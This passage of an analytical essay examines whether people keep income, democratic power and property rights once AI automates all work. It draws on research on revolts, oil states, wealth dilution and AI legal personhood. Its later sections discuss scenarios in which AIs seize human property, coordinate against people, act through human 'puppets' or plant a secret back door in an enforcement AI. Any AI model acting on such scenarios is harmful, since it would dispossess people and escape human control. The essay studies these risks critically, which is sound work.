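| | Cost of conceding | Cost of strikes | Expected loss from revolt | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work and the policing | 25 | 10 | 30% × 70 = 21 | Concedes |
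| Machines do the work | 25 | 0 | 30% × 70 = 21 | Refuses |
| Machines also do the policing | 25 | 0 | 1% × 70 = 0.7 | Refuses |

The table leaves incomes unchanged, but full automation would change them too. People without wages would have less to lose from a revolt, so they would be more willing to attempt one. The owners of the machines would receive all 100, so they would have more to lose.

Owners who care only about money and stand to lose 100 in a successful revolt will agree to a demand for 40 if the revolt has more than a 40 percent chance of success. If the economy grows tenfold and the demand stays at 40, any chance above 4 percent is enough, because the owners now stand to lose 1,000. But if people demand 40 percent of whatever the economy produces, the threshold stays at 40 percent however rich the country becomes. Owners who faced a weak threat might therefore agree to keep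 everyone fed but refuse to share the growth. If the police could stop every revolt, fear of revolt would give owners no reason even to keep people fed.

### Taking the vote back

People in today's democracies already have the vote, so owners would have to take it away or find a way around it. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) consider elites who can stage a coup. In their model, democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a motive to overthrow it. The motive is stronger in very unequal countries, so those countries are less likely to remain democratic. The model therefore implies that full automation would make democracy less likely to last if it raises inequality as much as Trammell and Patel expect.

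Democracies tend to last. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites data showing that all 27 countries that were democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020, though some, including Germany, had dictatorships in between. It attributes this partly to political parties and trade unions, which would lose what they have built if democracy fell, and partly to voters' greater control over the army. But under full automation, trade unions would have no workers to organise, and a robot army might obey whoever held its passwords.

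Elites can also allow elections but keep them from having much effect. After the American Civil War, former slaves gained the vote, but Southern landowners used intimidation, violence and new voting restrictions to keep control of the region and its cheap labour. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a "captured democracy". Former slaves did much of the farm work, but being economically necessary was not enough to protect their vote.

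### Was fear of revolt really the reason?

There is considerable evidence that threats of revolt lead to democracy. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues find that such threats prompted reforms in nineteenth-century Europe, in Africa and in Britain in 1832. In one of the studies behind this conclusion, Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after an upheaval in a nearby country.

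Daniel Treisman's survey of democratisation between 1800 and 2015 gives the model more mixed support. Mass protest or other popular mobilisation came before at least three quarters of the cases, but he thinks elites chose democracy deliberately in only about a third and brought it about by mistake in most of the others. The Academy replies that he defines mistakes extremely broadly, including cases where rulers could merely have been better informed.

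von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic, and the fairly well-armed Libyans still needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. He puts more weight on governments' need for large armies and educated workers. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when leaders were asking ordinary people to risk their lives.

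This explanation is no more comforting, because automation would remove those needs too. Other possible causes do not depend on labour. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing moral values and parties' competition for new voters probably helped extend the vote, especially to women. The belief that everyone should have a vote could survive the end of paid work, though nobody knows how long it would last if powerful people gained by abandoning it.

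### Garfinkel's valley

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applies these ideas to automation and concludes that democracy will probably decline over the next several centuries. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and some form of dictatorship was the norm for all but the last 200. He points out that democracy in ancient Greece also lasted only a few centuries.

He thinks industry made democracy unusually acceptable to the rich. A landowner has much to fear from poor voters, who can divide up his fields. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefit from some of what voters want, such as schools that train their workers. Meanwhile, workers in cities can organise more easily, and conscripts can refuse to serve.

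Full automation would reverse much of this. Owners would gain nothing from public schools. Strikes and draft resistance would have no force, and revolts would have little if machines could put down protests. Voters who lived on welfare payments would probably demand more redistribution. Garfinkel therefore suggests that the period between industrialisation and automation may just happen to suit democracy.

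One part of the argument is less convincing. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile, and owners who can move their capital abroad have less to fear from voters. They might tolerate elections that could not cost them much, but preserving democracy in this way would not give people an income to replace their wages.

The historical pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the comments on *Is democracy a fad?*, a reader objected that Garfinkel gave no statistics on how often centuries-long trends reverse. Garfinkel welcomed the objection and said a database of such trends would help. His economic argument is the better reason to worry, because it does not depend on how often such trends reverse.

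### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) warns that governments could stop investing in their citizens. It argues that governments and companies look after people because people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on income taxes gains when its citizens become more productive, so it builds schools and roads and maintains honest courts. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, educating a child would bring the government no extra revenue.

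Drago and Laine also expect competition between countries to discourage redistribution, because a country that spent its AI revenue on a universal basic income might fall behind one that spent it on more AI. They suggest watching where tax revenue comes from. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue, so the shift toward relying on companies for revenue had barely begun.

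The argument applies better to dictatorships than to democracies. Politicians need votes to win elections, and a person without a job has as many votes as anyone else. Parents might vote for good schools even if education added nothing to output. Drago and Laine accept much of this, and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse.

Kulveit and colleagues explain how elections might continue while voters lost influence. Governments now depend on people to pay taxes, to serve as police and soldiers, and to write and apply the law. This dependence gives people some power over the state. A general cannot be sure that his soldiers will fire on a crowd that may include their relatives, and an official can decline to enforce a cruel rule. Machines in these roles might do whatever they were told, and could also detect and stop a protest before it grew.

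The law could also become harder for citizens to use. If AI systems drafted most legislation and advised politicians on what to pass, citizens might need AI to find out their rights. They could still vote out a government, but the next one might take the same advice from the same systems.

Redistribution could even weaken people's political position. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have to keep those citizens reasonably cooperative. If the state instead collects money from AI companies and pays it to everyone, citizens rely on it for income without supplying its revenue. It could threaten to stop a protester's payments, for example. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that solving the income problem this way makes people more reliant on governments just as governments have less reason to serve them.

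### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' earnings. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. They can pay soldiers and officials without taxing the public, and they can buy the loyalty of powerful families and the army.

Many studies have found that countries with more oil are less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2008) argued that oil might not be the cause. Bad government, for example, may leave a country with a dictator and also stop it from developing industries other than oil. The published version of their paper, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), identifies lasting differences between countries as the most serious source of error in earlier work. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on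 oil or minerals did not undermine democracy or make transitions to it less complete.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same historical data, which begin in 1800. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo could be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since then. This may be because many governments in developing countries took over oil income in the 1970s that foreign companies had kept until then. If so, an AI company's profits would strengthen a government only if the government could tax them or take them over.

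Dictators with similar oil incomes have also treated their people differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money.

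Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference largely to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies faced credible threats of revolt and built welfare states in response, as the inequality predicts. This suggests that rulers with oil money will still share it if they have something to fear. It also suggests that Omanis might have received much less if their sultan had had a robot army capable of suppressing a revolt.

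Norway is rich in oil and very democratic, but it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and little corruption, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway also still needs its taxpayers, because oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

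Even an oil state like Saudi Arabia needs engineers to run the wells, clerks to staff the ministries and soldiers to guard the palace. It can hire some of them abroad, but it still depends on people, and its soldiers can stage a coup. It also has some reason to develop its citizens' skills, since the oil may run out. A government with machines for all these jobs would need its people even less, so in this respect the danger is probably greater than in oil states.

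In other respects, the comparison with oil states may overstate the risk of neglect. Many of the worst-governed oil states were poor and undemocratic before they had oil, while several leading AI countries are rich democracies, more like Norway. A fully automated economy might also be so productive that feeding everyone would cost its rulers almost nothing. The evidence makes it fairly plausible that governments neglect people they do not need, but established democratic institutions seem to offer real protection.

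### Are pensioners a counterexample?

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Essentially every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers do not value much, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. These payments have lasted for generations without pensioners needing to threaten a strike or a revolution.

But pensioners have other advantages. They vote, usually in greater numbers than the young. Most worked and paid taxes for decades, so others feel they have earned their pensions. Their working children would have to support them if the state did not, and expect to retire one day themselves. A government that abolished pensions would anger the workers and soldiers it depends on.

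People disabled from birth are a better test, because many have never had a job. They still receive support in rich countries, which is evidence that moral concern has some effect. But they too have relatives who work, and any worker could become disabled and need the same help.

Foreign aid shows how little people may receive when they depend on the compassion of others over whom they have no political power. Poor people in foreign countries have neither votes nor much economic importance in the countries that could help them, and rich countries give well under 1 percent of their income in aid. The comparison is too harsh for citizens who lose their economic weight, since voters care more about their fellow citizens than about foreigners.

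People without work would also be far more numerous than today's pensioners. They would have more power than pensioners if elections still decided policy, because they would be nearly the whole electorate, but less if elections stopped mattering, because they would have no working relatives to take their side. Pensioners therefore show that people can keep an income without working, but they are poor evidence that democracy would last if nobody worked.

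### Why owners might go on paying

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, mainly because high taxes would no longer discourage work. People also regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so a government might be able to equalise capital income without setting a precedent for violating people's rights more generally.

This is true, but Garfinkel draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. If taxing the rich did little harm to the economy and seemed fair to most voters, the rich would fear elections more and have a stronger motive to abolish them. Automation would probably make redistribution easier to carry out but harder to keep. Which effect matters more depends on whether owners could defeat the voters.

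Owners might also force one another to keep paying. Trammell and Ho point out that when a rich man cheats on his taxes today, other people's taxes fund the courts and police who catch him. Those people pay because they would be treated the same way if they cheated. Suppose ten owners support everyone else in a country. If one stops paying, the other nine can force him to resume, even if the recipients have no power.

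This arrangement is weak because it could enforce almost any rule. The ten owners could agree to keep paying for courts and police but stop paying for everyone else's food, and each would save money without cheating. Trammell and Ho recognise that people may want a stronger guarantee than a game among the wealthy. They note that owners could in principle sustain purely voluntary gifts in the same way, by refusing to cooperate with anyone who did not give. But they add that a shock or a renegotiation could end this, and that nobody proposes relying on it.

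### Power that does not come from work

Trammell and Patel argue that people can have real power without being necessary for production. Being "sufficient for destruction" may be enough, and AI could spread that ability widely, for instance by making it easier to engineer a dangerous virus. They do not want citizens to threaten one another with viruses, but they think a society could, with some imagination, give people enough power to demand a say in how it is run without giving them enough to devastate the world. They compare this to going to the gym, which people began to do when their jobs no longer kept them fit.

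The general point seems right, since a threat can work even if nobody needs the person who makes it. But governments would have good reason to suppress the ability to make viruses, and few people would object. A power to destroy is also much harder to use in moderation than a strike, which workers can end as soon as their employer gives way.

Kill switches are closer to a strike because they would let citizens shut down, redirect or even destroy machines they owned. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be immensely risky if done badly. They offer it mainly as an extreme example of what control over capital could mean.

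How well the switches worked would depend on which machines people owned. Suppose an automated economy produces 100 a year and citizens want a payment of 40. They own power stations that account for only 5 of the 100, but nothing else can run without them. Shutting them down for half a year would cost the other owners about 48, so paying the 40 would be cheaper. If citizens instead owned ordinary robots that anyone could replace, a shutdown would mostly reduce their own income.

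Owners would therefore try to build their own power stations, as employers have tried to replace strikers. Citizens would also have to act together, because one person's switch would achieve little. Yet if a small group could turn off a country's electricity, it could blackmail everyone else, and so could a foreign government that hacked the devices. The state could reduce these risks by allowing a shutdown only after a majority vote, but then it would have to count the votes honestly and leave the switches connected.

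Such a system would be much easier to introduce before full automation than afterwards, because workers who can still strike have something to bargain with. Once owners no longer feared strikes, they would have little reason to agree to it.

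## Could human owners be crowded out by ordinary market growth?

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that people would gradually lose most of their share of capital through ordinary investment and trade, even if they owned all of it at the start of full automation and lived in peace, with everyone obeying the law and nobody seizing anyone's property.

He argues in part that new technology creates new kinds of capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories, canals and railways then offered much higher returns, and the people who built them became richer than the landowners. In the next century, owners of today's shares and houses might be overtaken in the same way by owners of new kinds of capital.

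People who try to own a little of everything through a stock-market fund could still be crowded out, because the fund excludes companies that are still private, and Millidge thinks that new firms account for most of the growth in an economic upheaval. Many of these firms also need little outside money. For example, a factory owner in 1800 could start with a small loan and pay for his second factory with the profits of the first, without selling a share.

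Investors also fail to capture all the value of what they do provide. Suppose an AI-run company could make $1 million a year on a piece of land that a farmer would rent for $50,000. A landlord who knew this could charge nearly $1 million. A landlord who understands farming but not AI might ask for only $200,000, leaving the company with $800,000. Millidge thinks such losses are unavoidable when an economy changes quickly, because nobody can predict what anything will be worth to its user.

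His last point, about control, is that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and that the gap would widen if the managers were AIs that thought faster than any human. Someone with a tiny stake in thousands of companies can't check whether one of them pays its suppliers too much.

Millidge expects that during this period, which could last for decades or centuries, people will live much better than they do now even as their share of the economy shrinks.

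### What happened to the aristocrats

Millidge's historical evidence is the decline of the landed aristocracy. The aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, but became a minor player within one or two centuries.

Clark and Cummins (2013), in *Intergenerational Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, measured how quickly rich English families lost their lead. They collected the estates of 21,618 people with rare surnames and picked out the surnames whose bearers had been richest in 1858–1887. The table converts their results into multiples of average wealth. (The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to the very largest fortunes.)

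| Year of death | Wealth of the rich surnames, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|
| 1858–1887 | About 190 |
| 1888–1917 | 27 |
| 1918–1952 | 10 |
| 1953–1987 | 5 |
| 1999–2011 | 4 |

These families lost about 98 percent of their relative wealth but were still much richer than most people. The underlying rate of decline hardly changed, although the top rate of inheritance tax rose from about 4 percent for the first generation to an average of 69 percent for those who died between 1960 and 1993.

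This fits Millidge's general picture, but it is a poor test of what happened to landowners. Clark and Cummins chose the surnames for their wealth, so the group includes bankers such as the Rothschilds. The early records also leave out land.

Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, studied the hereditary peers themselves. They found that peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War and had no link to the price of farmland. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value in the decades around 1900, but the peers did not become poorer with it. According to The Conversation, their average estate fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, in today's money, and then recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. On average, peers never dropped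 out of the richest 1 percent. (The true figures are higher, because the records leave out family trusts.)

If market growth had been enough to displace the aristocrats, as Millidge suggests, their decline should have started well before 1918. But it began around the time the government doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40 percent. Other rich people's share of wealth fell too. The richest 1 percent of Britons owned about 70 percent of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 percent in the early 1980s.

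But the peers' share of the national total was already shrinking before the 1920s, because their wealth roughly kept pace with income per person while the population grew. AIs could multiply much faster than the British did, so human owners' share could shrink faster too.

The weakest part of the comparison is that industrialists worked for themselves. If they had all been loyal servants of dukes, the dukes would have ended up owning the factories. Whether people would be crowded out therefore depends on whether AIs work for themselves or for human owners.

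### How fast a share shrinks

The dilution is easy to calculate. Call the time in which the economy grows by 10 percent a round, and suppose that people lose 1 percent of their share in each round. They own 99 percent of all wealth after the first round and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, after 100. But their wealth still grows, because

1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089

which is an increase of 8.9 percent a round. After 100 rounds they are about 5,000 times as rich as they were at the start, in an economy that is 13,800 times as large.

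The result depends heavily on what leaks. In this example, AIs gain 1 percent of everything people own, which equals about 11 percent of people's gains in each round. The table compares this with two other cases.

| What people lose each round | Human share after 100 rounds | Human wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of their gains | 91% | 12,600 times as large |
| 1% of their share | 37% | 5,000 times |
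| Half of their gains | 1% | 130 times |

Millidge thinks that owners of the old capital have usually kept less than half of the value that a new economy creates, so the last row may be closest to what he expects. People in that row are still 130 times as rich as they were, but they lose their majority of the economy after only 15 rounds, compared with 69 rounds if they lost 1 percent of their share each time. At today's growth rates of perhaps 3 percent a year, 69 rounds would take about 220 years. At 10 percent a year, they would take 69 years.

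Once AIs owned some capital, they could also overtake people without any further leaks. Korinek mentions that they might accumulate more because they are more patient. Suppose AIs own 1 percent of all capital, all capital earns 10 percent a year, people spend half of their income from it, and AIs reinvest all of theirs. Human wealth would grow by 5 percent a year and AI wealth by 10 percent, so the AIs would catch up after about 99 years.

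None of this makes anyone poorer, as long as prices stay the same. But people with 1 percent of the wealth might be rich enough to buy whatever they liked and still be unable to stop a project that the owners of the other 99 percent wanted.

### Can an AI own anything?

Market growth can reduce the share of wealth that humans own only if AIs, or AI-run firms that answer to no human owner, can hold wealth for themselves. If a woman founds an AI-run company and becomes a billionaire, wealth becomes less equal among people, but the human share stays the same.

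An AI cannot own property in its own name under American law, and some states have explicitly banned AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. North Dakota and Utah have since passed similar laws. AI Frontiers counts Tennessee as a fourth state, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June. That listing may have been out of date, since AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that both houses had passed the bill by April and sent it to the governor.

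More states may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. According to AI Frontiers, recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin also list things an AI may not do, including owning property and holding corporate office.

These laws do not affect companies, which can already own property, make contracts and go to court. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons. The rule does not prevent human directors from following an AI's advice on every decision. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also propose a new type of company that AIs would run and people would own.

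A company like this would still belong to its shareholders, so on paper people would go on owning everything. But if its AI managers always found a good reason to reinvest the profits, the shareholders might go 50 years without receiving a dividend. A charitable foundation has no shareholders. If its trustees did whatever an AI recommended, its wealth would serve the AI's purposes even though the AI owned none of it.

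If human owners were crowded out under present law, they would mostly lose control of what they own, and ownership records would not show it. Their recorded share would fall only if the law changed.

Millidge's remedy is to prevent AIs from becoming independent, which he describes as being able to copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He thinks companies have little direct incentive to build such AIs. He seems right about ownership, since a company might well want an AI that could run a factory for ten years without supervision but has no obvious reason to let it keep the profits. Growiec and colleagues, however, think that competition for market share and profits could push companies to give AIs authority over the money the AIs earn, and that AIs could also act through human "puppets".

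### A slow human economy beside a fast one

Growiec and colleagues describe what might happen if AIs controlled their own earnings but respected human property. People and AIs would each accumulate machines, in two coexisting economies. The human economy would use human work and perhaps simple AI tools, and would grow slowly. The AI economy would become increasingly self-contained, and its share of all capital would approach 100 percent.

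Suppose the human economy starts at 99 and grows by 2 percent a year, while the AI economy starts at 1 and grows by 20 percent. They are the same size after 28 years. After 50 years the human economy has reached 266 and the AI economy 9,100, so people have less than 3 percent of the total. But if the population stays constant, people are also 2.7 times as rich as they were at the start, about what half a century of ordinary growth would bring.

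Millidge's investors do much better than this because they own shares in the fast economy, while people in the dual economy own only the slow part. These people would gain a great deal by moving some of their capital into the fast part, but AIs that could finance their own growth would not need to sell them shares. Growiec and colleagues note that, for a country's residents, income that goes to independent AIs is like income that goes to foreigners. It does not increase inequality at home, and may even reduce it, but the residents can't spend it.

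The model leaves out land and energy, which makes the two economies look more separate than they would be. At the start, people would own all the land, including any that the AIs needed for solar panels and factories. If they rented it out instead of selling it, their rental income would rise as the AI economy grew, giving them a share of its growth. But only landowners would receive this income, while everybody else would face higher rents.

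### When a smaller share means less food

Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. Even if that conflict stayed within the law and took the form of bidding, people could lose. What they can afford depends on

human wealth ÷ price

so their growing wealth does not help them if the price of something they need grows faster.

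The supply of land is nearly fixed. If buyers always spend the same fraction of total income on it, its price rises as fast as the economy, by 10 percent a round in the earlier example. Human wealth rises by only 8.9 percent, so the amount of land people can afford falls by 1 percent a round, the same rate as their share of the economy. After 100 rounds they are 5,000 times as rich but can afford only 37 percent as much land.

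It would be worse if the price of food rose faster than the economy grew. A family with an income of $100,000 might spend $10,000 on food. If its income grows by 8.9 percent a round and the price of food by 12 percent, the same food will cost its entire income after 82 rounds, even though that income will be more than 1,000 times what it was.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain how the price of land could rise faster than the economy grows. If producers can't easily replace land with other inputs, landowners receive a growing share of income as machines multiply. Rents can't outgrow the economy forever, because they can't exceed total income. If natural resources receive 5 percent of income now, their rents can outgrow the economy by a factor of 20 at most. But within that limit, rents could still become far too high for a family that rents its home and buys its food.

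People have already been outbid for food in this way. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives the example of biofuels, which turn crops into car fuel and which it links to recent famines. The drivers who bought the fuel could pay more for the crops than hungry people could, without stealing anything or wishing anyone harm. The paper argues that if most growth happened in, for example, a virtual economy while food remained scarce, a tiny share of total income would buy very little food, and most people might not survive.

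In Korinek's model, this danger might be hard to see at first. What people and machines use must add up to total output, which depends on human work, machine work and something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Machines that are not very productive compete with people for these resources. More productive machines can benefit people because they produce more than they use. The danger arises later, if machines become so numerous that the fixed resource limits further production.

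Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to gain at first from trading with AIs, which would mostly use things that people have little use for, such as silicon. But the computing power available at a given price has roughly doubled every two years, while a human body needs as much food as ever. The same resources would therefore support more and more AIs but about the same number of people. As AIs multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy until people had to cut back.

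The human population might then shrink without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that many couples might decide they could not afford two children, given the price of housing and education. In financial terms, this could be compared to horse breeders' decision to stop rearing foals when it was no longer profitable, except that the couples would want children for their own sake.

The danger is closer for some resources than for others. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy that the earth receives from the sun, so a very small share of that energy could cover all their current use. If their share of the economy fell by 1 percent a round, it would reach 0.1 percent after almost 700 rounds. Food is a more immediate worry, because farming takes up a large part of the world's usable land. AI might relieve a land shortage by raising crop yields,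 or by building its solar panels in deserts or in space.

### Reserved land and indexed payments

Korinek lists three kinds of protection: a guaranteed subsistence income, a "human reservation", and efforts to steer technology in directions better for people.

The reservation could be a legal rule rather than a place where people had to live. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that since people start out owning some of the scarce resources, the law could forbid them to transfer these to AIs. A family with a house and ten acres of farmland could then keep living there and eating what it grew, no matter how much an AI company would have paid for the land. Energy is different because people use it up, so they would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year.

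Forbidding people to sell their land could protect them. Korinek and Stiglitz think people would be tempted to sell, because they may be less patient than AIs and because AIs could earn more from the land and so offer more for it. Suppose an acre yields $800 a year as a farm and $50,000 as part of a data centre. The owner of ten acres could sell them for enough to live well for decades. If food and housing then became ten times as expensive, she or her children might not be able to buy back even one acre.

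A ban on land sales would not protect people without land. If owners could still let their fields to AI companies, tenants would lose their farms and food would become scarcer, even though humans still owned every acre. To keep food affordable, the law would have to reserve some land for growing it. In the example, this would cost more than $49,000 a year for each reserved acre. A government could instead allow the data centres, tax their rents, and use the money to buy food, as long as somebody still had enough land to grow it.

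Payments that rise with the cost of living would let people choose what to buy. Linking a payment to prices does not stop it from shrinking as a share of a growing economy, but it can keep people fed if the government chooses the right prices. Suppose the price of food doubles and the price of everything else halves. Someone who spends half her money on food needs 25 percent more to buy the same things, but someone who spends 80 percent on food needs 70 percent more. If the payment rose only with the average shopper's costs, the poorest recipients would go hungry while official inflation was moderate.

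Its cost would also be hard to predict, because it would depend on how much AI companies were willing to bid for land. A land tax could cover at least part of this risk, because companies that bid up the price of land raise both the cost of feeding people and the rents that the government can tax. The tax would raise little revenue while land was cheap, but little would be needed then.

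## Would human property rights be respected once people are no longer needed?

Owning something means having a claim that other people honour. A woman who owns 100 shares in a robot company in practice has an entry in a register. She receives dividends because the company pays whoever is on the register and a court would order it to pay if it stopped. If the company, the keeper of the register and the court all ignored her claim, she would receive nothing from her shares, even if the robots kept working.

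Economic models of AI mostly assume that human property rights will be respected, and Growiec and colleagues do so explicitly. They write that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property, capture all physical capital and set people's incomes at any level, possibly zero. They then analyse taxes and transfers assuming that this does not happen.

These assumptions are reasonable for studying taxes, but critics of such models object that economists tend to forget them when making predictions. Property depends on a state that can detect violations and has the force and the will to stop them. Full automation could change all three, so forecasting capital income also requires forecasting what government will do. If a prediction rests on ten independent assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is less than 1 percent.

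Ordinary market growth can crowd people out while everyone still obeys the law. A separate question is why anyone would keep obeying laws that benefit people who produce nothing.

### Why AIs might leave idle owners alone

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would respect the property of people who do no work, provided that AIs could own property too. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

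Assadi starts with the example of Alaska. Everything people own there, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American in the other states. Those 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because people in other states would realise that they might be next. There would also be less to buy, since people wouldn't put much effort into a business, such as a restaurant, that the government might soon take.

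His main evidence is war communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. He told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people.

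Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't explain all of this. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, not property from people who produce nothing. After the Second World War, the Japanese government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell about a third of the country's farmland to the state, and inflation soon made the money they received almost worthless. The state resold the land to the tenants who farmed it, and farm output did not collapse.

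Assadi's argument therefore depends on AIs expecting to become idle themselves. Suppose a bookkeeping AI has saved its wages for ten years. It can expect a better model to eventually make its work worthless, which would put it in the same position as people who live on dividends. If AIs had by then set the precedent that those who do no work may lose what they own, it would stand to lose its savings. So it has reason to oppose seizing human property even if it neither needs nor likes people.

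The best AIs might not expect to become obsolete, but they could still need weaker ones. If the weaker AIs did 40 percent of the work, they might demand higher pay or stop working after seeing what happened to people. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the related argument that if AIs had secure legal ownership of the computers they run on, the law would protect them from one another as well as from people, and a violent takeover would be an inefficient strategy.

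### How much would AIs have to lose?

The strength of this argument depends on how much AIs already own. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and that AIs could take everything people have but would damage the economy by doing so, because they would no longer trust one another. As a group, they gain from the seizure if

share of output lost < share of income that goes to people

If people receive 90 of every 100 units of output and AIs receive 10, the AIs gain by seizing everything even if output then falls by 80 percent, as industrial output did in Russia, because they would have 20. If people receive only 1, the AIs lose from the seizure if output falls by more than 1 percent.

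If Assadi is right, human property is most at risk early on, when people own nearly everything, and becomes safer as AIs grow richer lawfully. The formula leaves out the chance that a seizure fails, which is probably also highest early on. Under current American law, AIs can't own anything, so they would have no property to lose.

If AIs had property rights, people could still own land, computers and ordinary companies, but they could not own the AIs or keep all of the AIs' wages. Assadi compares this to the end of slavery, after which former slaveholders kept their other property. He thinks companies would still build AIs if they could train the AIs to hand over much of their pay willingly, or if the law gave the companies a share of it. He sees this as an advantage because companies would then have a commercial reason to make AIs that share their goals.

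### Would AIs see themselves in idle people?

Filan doubts that human property rights would be respected once people are no longer needed. An American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's place, but AIs that did all the useful work might distinguish clearly between those who produce something and those who don't, and trust that distinction to hold. Assadi answers that any AI may one day be among those who don't produce anything.

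Old AIs would have less to fear if engineers could keep upgrading them instead of replacing them. Assadi raises this possibility and answers that people could perhaps be upgraded too, for example as digital copies of their brains. His answer is less convincing, because a company can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, as Filan points out, and nobody designed the human brain. Progress might also stop, leaving the best AIs with no successors to fear. Assadi thinks changing fashions could still put them out of work.

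Seizures could also spread by example. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take some human property, and that once one has done it, others have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs, the chance that at least one tries is 63 percent. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning", though he hopes that AIs will police one another.

Better coordination among AIs seems a more serious threat. If they could coordinate perfectly, they could agree to take property only from people. Assadi doubts that they could, because even fully rational parties may hide what they know or be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. If several AIs built another AI to enforce a treaty between them, one of them might secretly give it a back door. But AIs wouldn't need perfect coordination to agree on a single exception to property rights, and people with very different interests have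 agreed to exclude animals from those rights.

Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants only because ants can't understand an offer. People can understand one, even if AIs make more complicated deals among themselves. A man who sells ice cream on the beach doesn't understand Amazon's software or contracts, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. This comparison partly assumes what it is supposed to prove, because a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller.

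Pigs are a harder case for Assadi. Filan argues that people kill pigs even though animals have some grasp of not wanting to be killed. People who expect AIs to surpass them could give up meat to set a better precedent, but Filan believes that most people who work on AI risk have not. Assadi concedes that people have not behaved as his argument might suggest. He replies that animals don't respect such a rule themselves. He adds that most people have never thought about what more capable beings might do to them, whereas AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs are coming.

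People might also be able to inflict heavy losses on AIs that seized their property. Assadi points out that insurgents often do a lot of damage to armies they can't defeat, and Filan adds that the more valuable AIs' property becomes, the more there is to destroy. But AIs would have good reason to guard it well.

### Tasmanians and Cherokees

Strong groups took land from weaker ones many times in colonial history. Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often the weaker groups lost everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles after the conquest of Mexico, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. But he says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals in place because this made Mexico easier to govern. These families were still useful to their conquerors, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to owners whom nobody needs.

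He accepts that the British colonists of Tasmania probably did gain by taking everything. By his account, the Tasmanians had lost most of their technology during some 10,000 years of isolation, and they had no government the colonists could negotiate with. Colonists killed many of them and sent the few survivors to a penal settlement.

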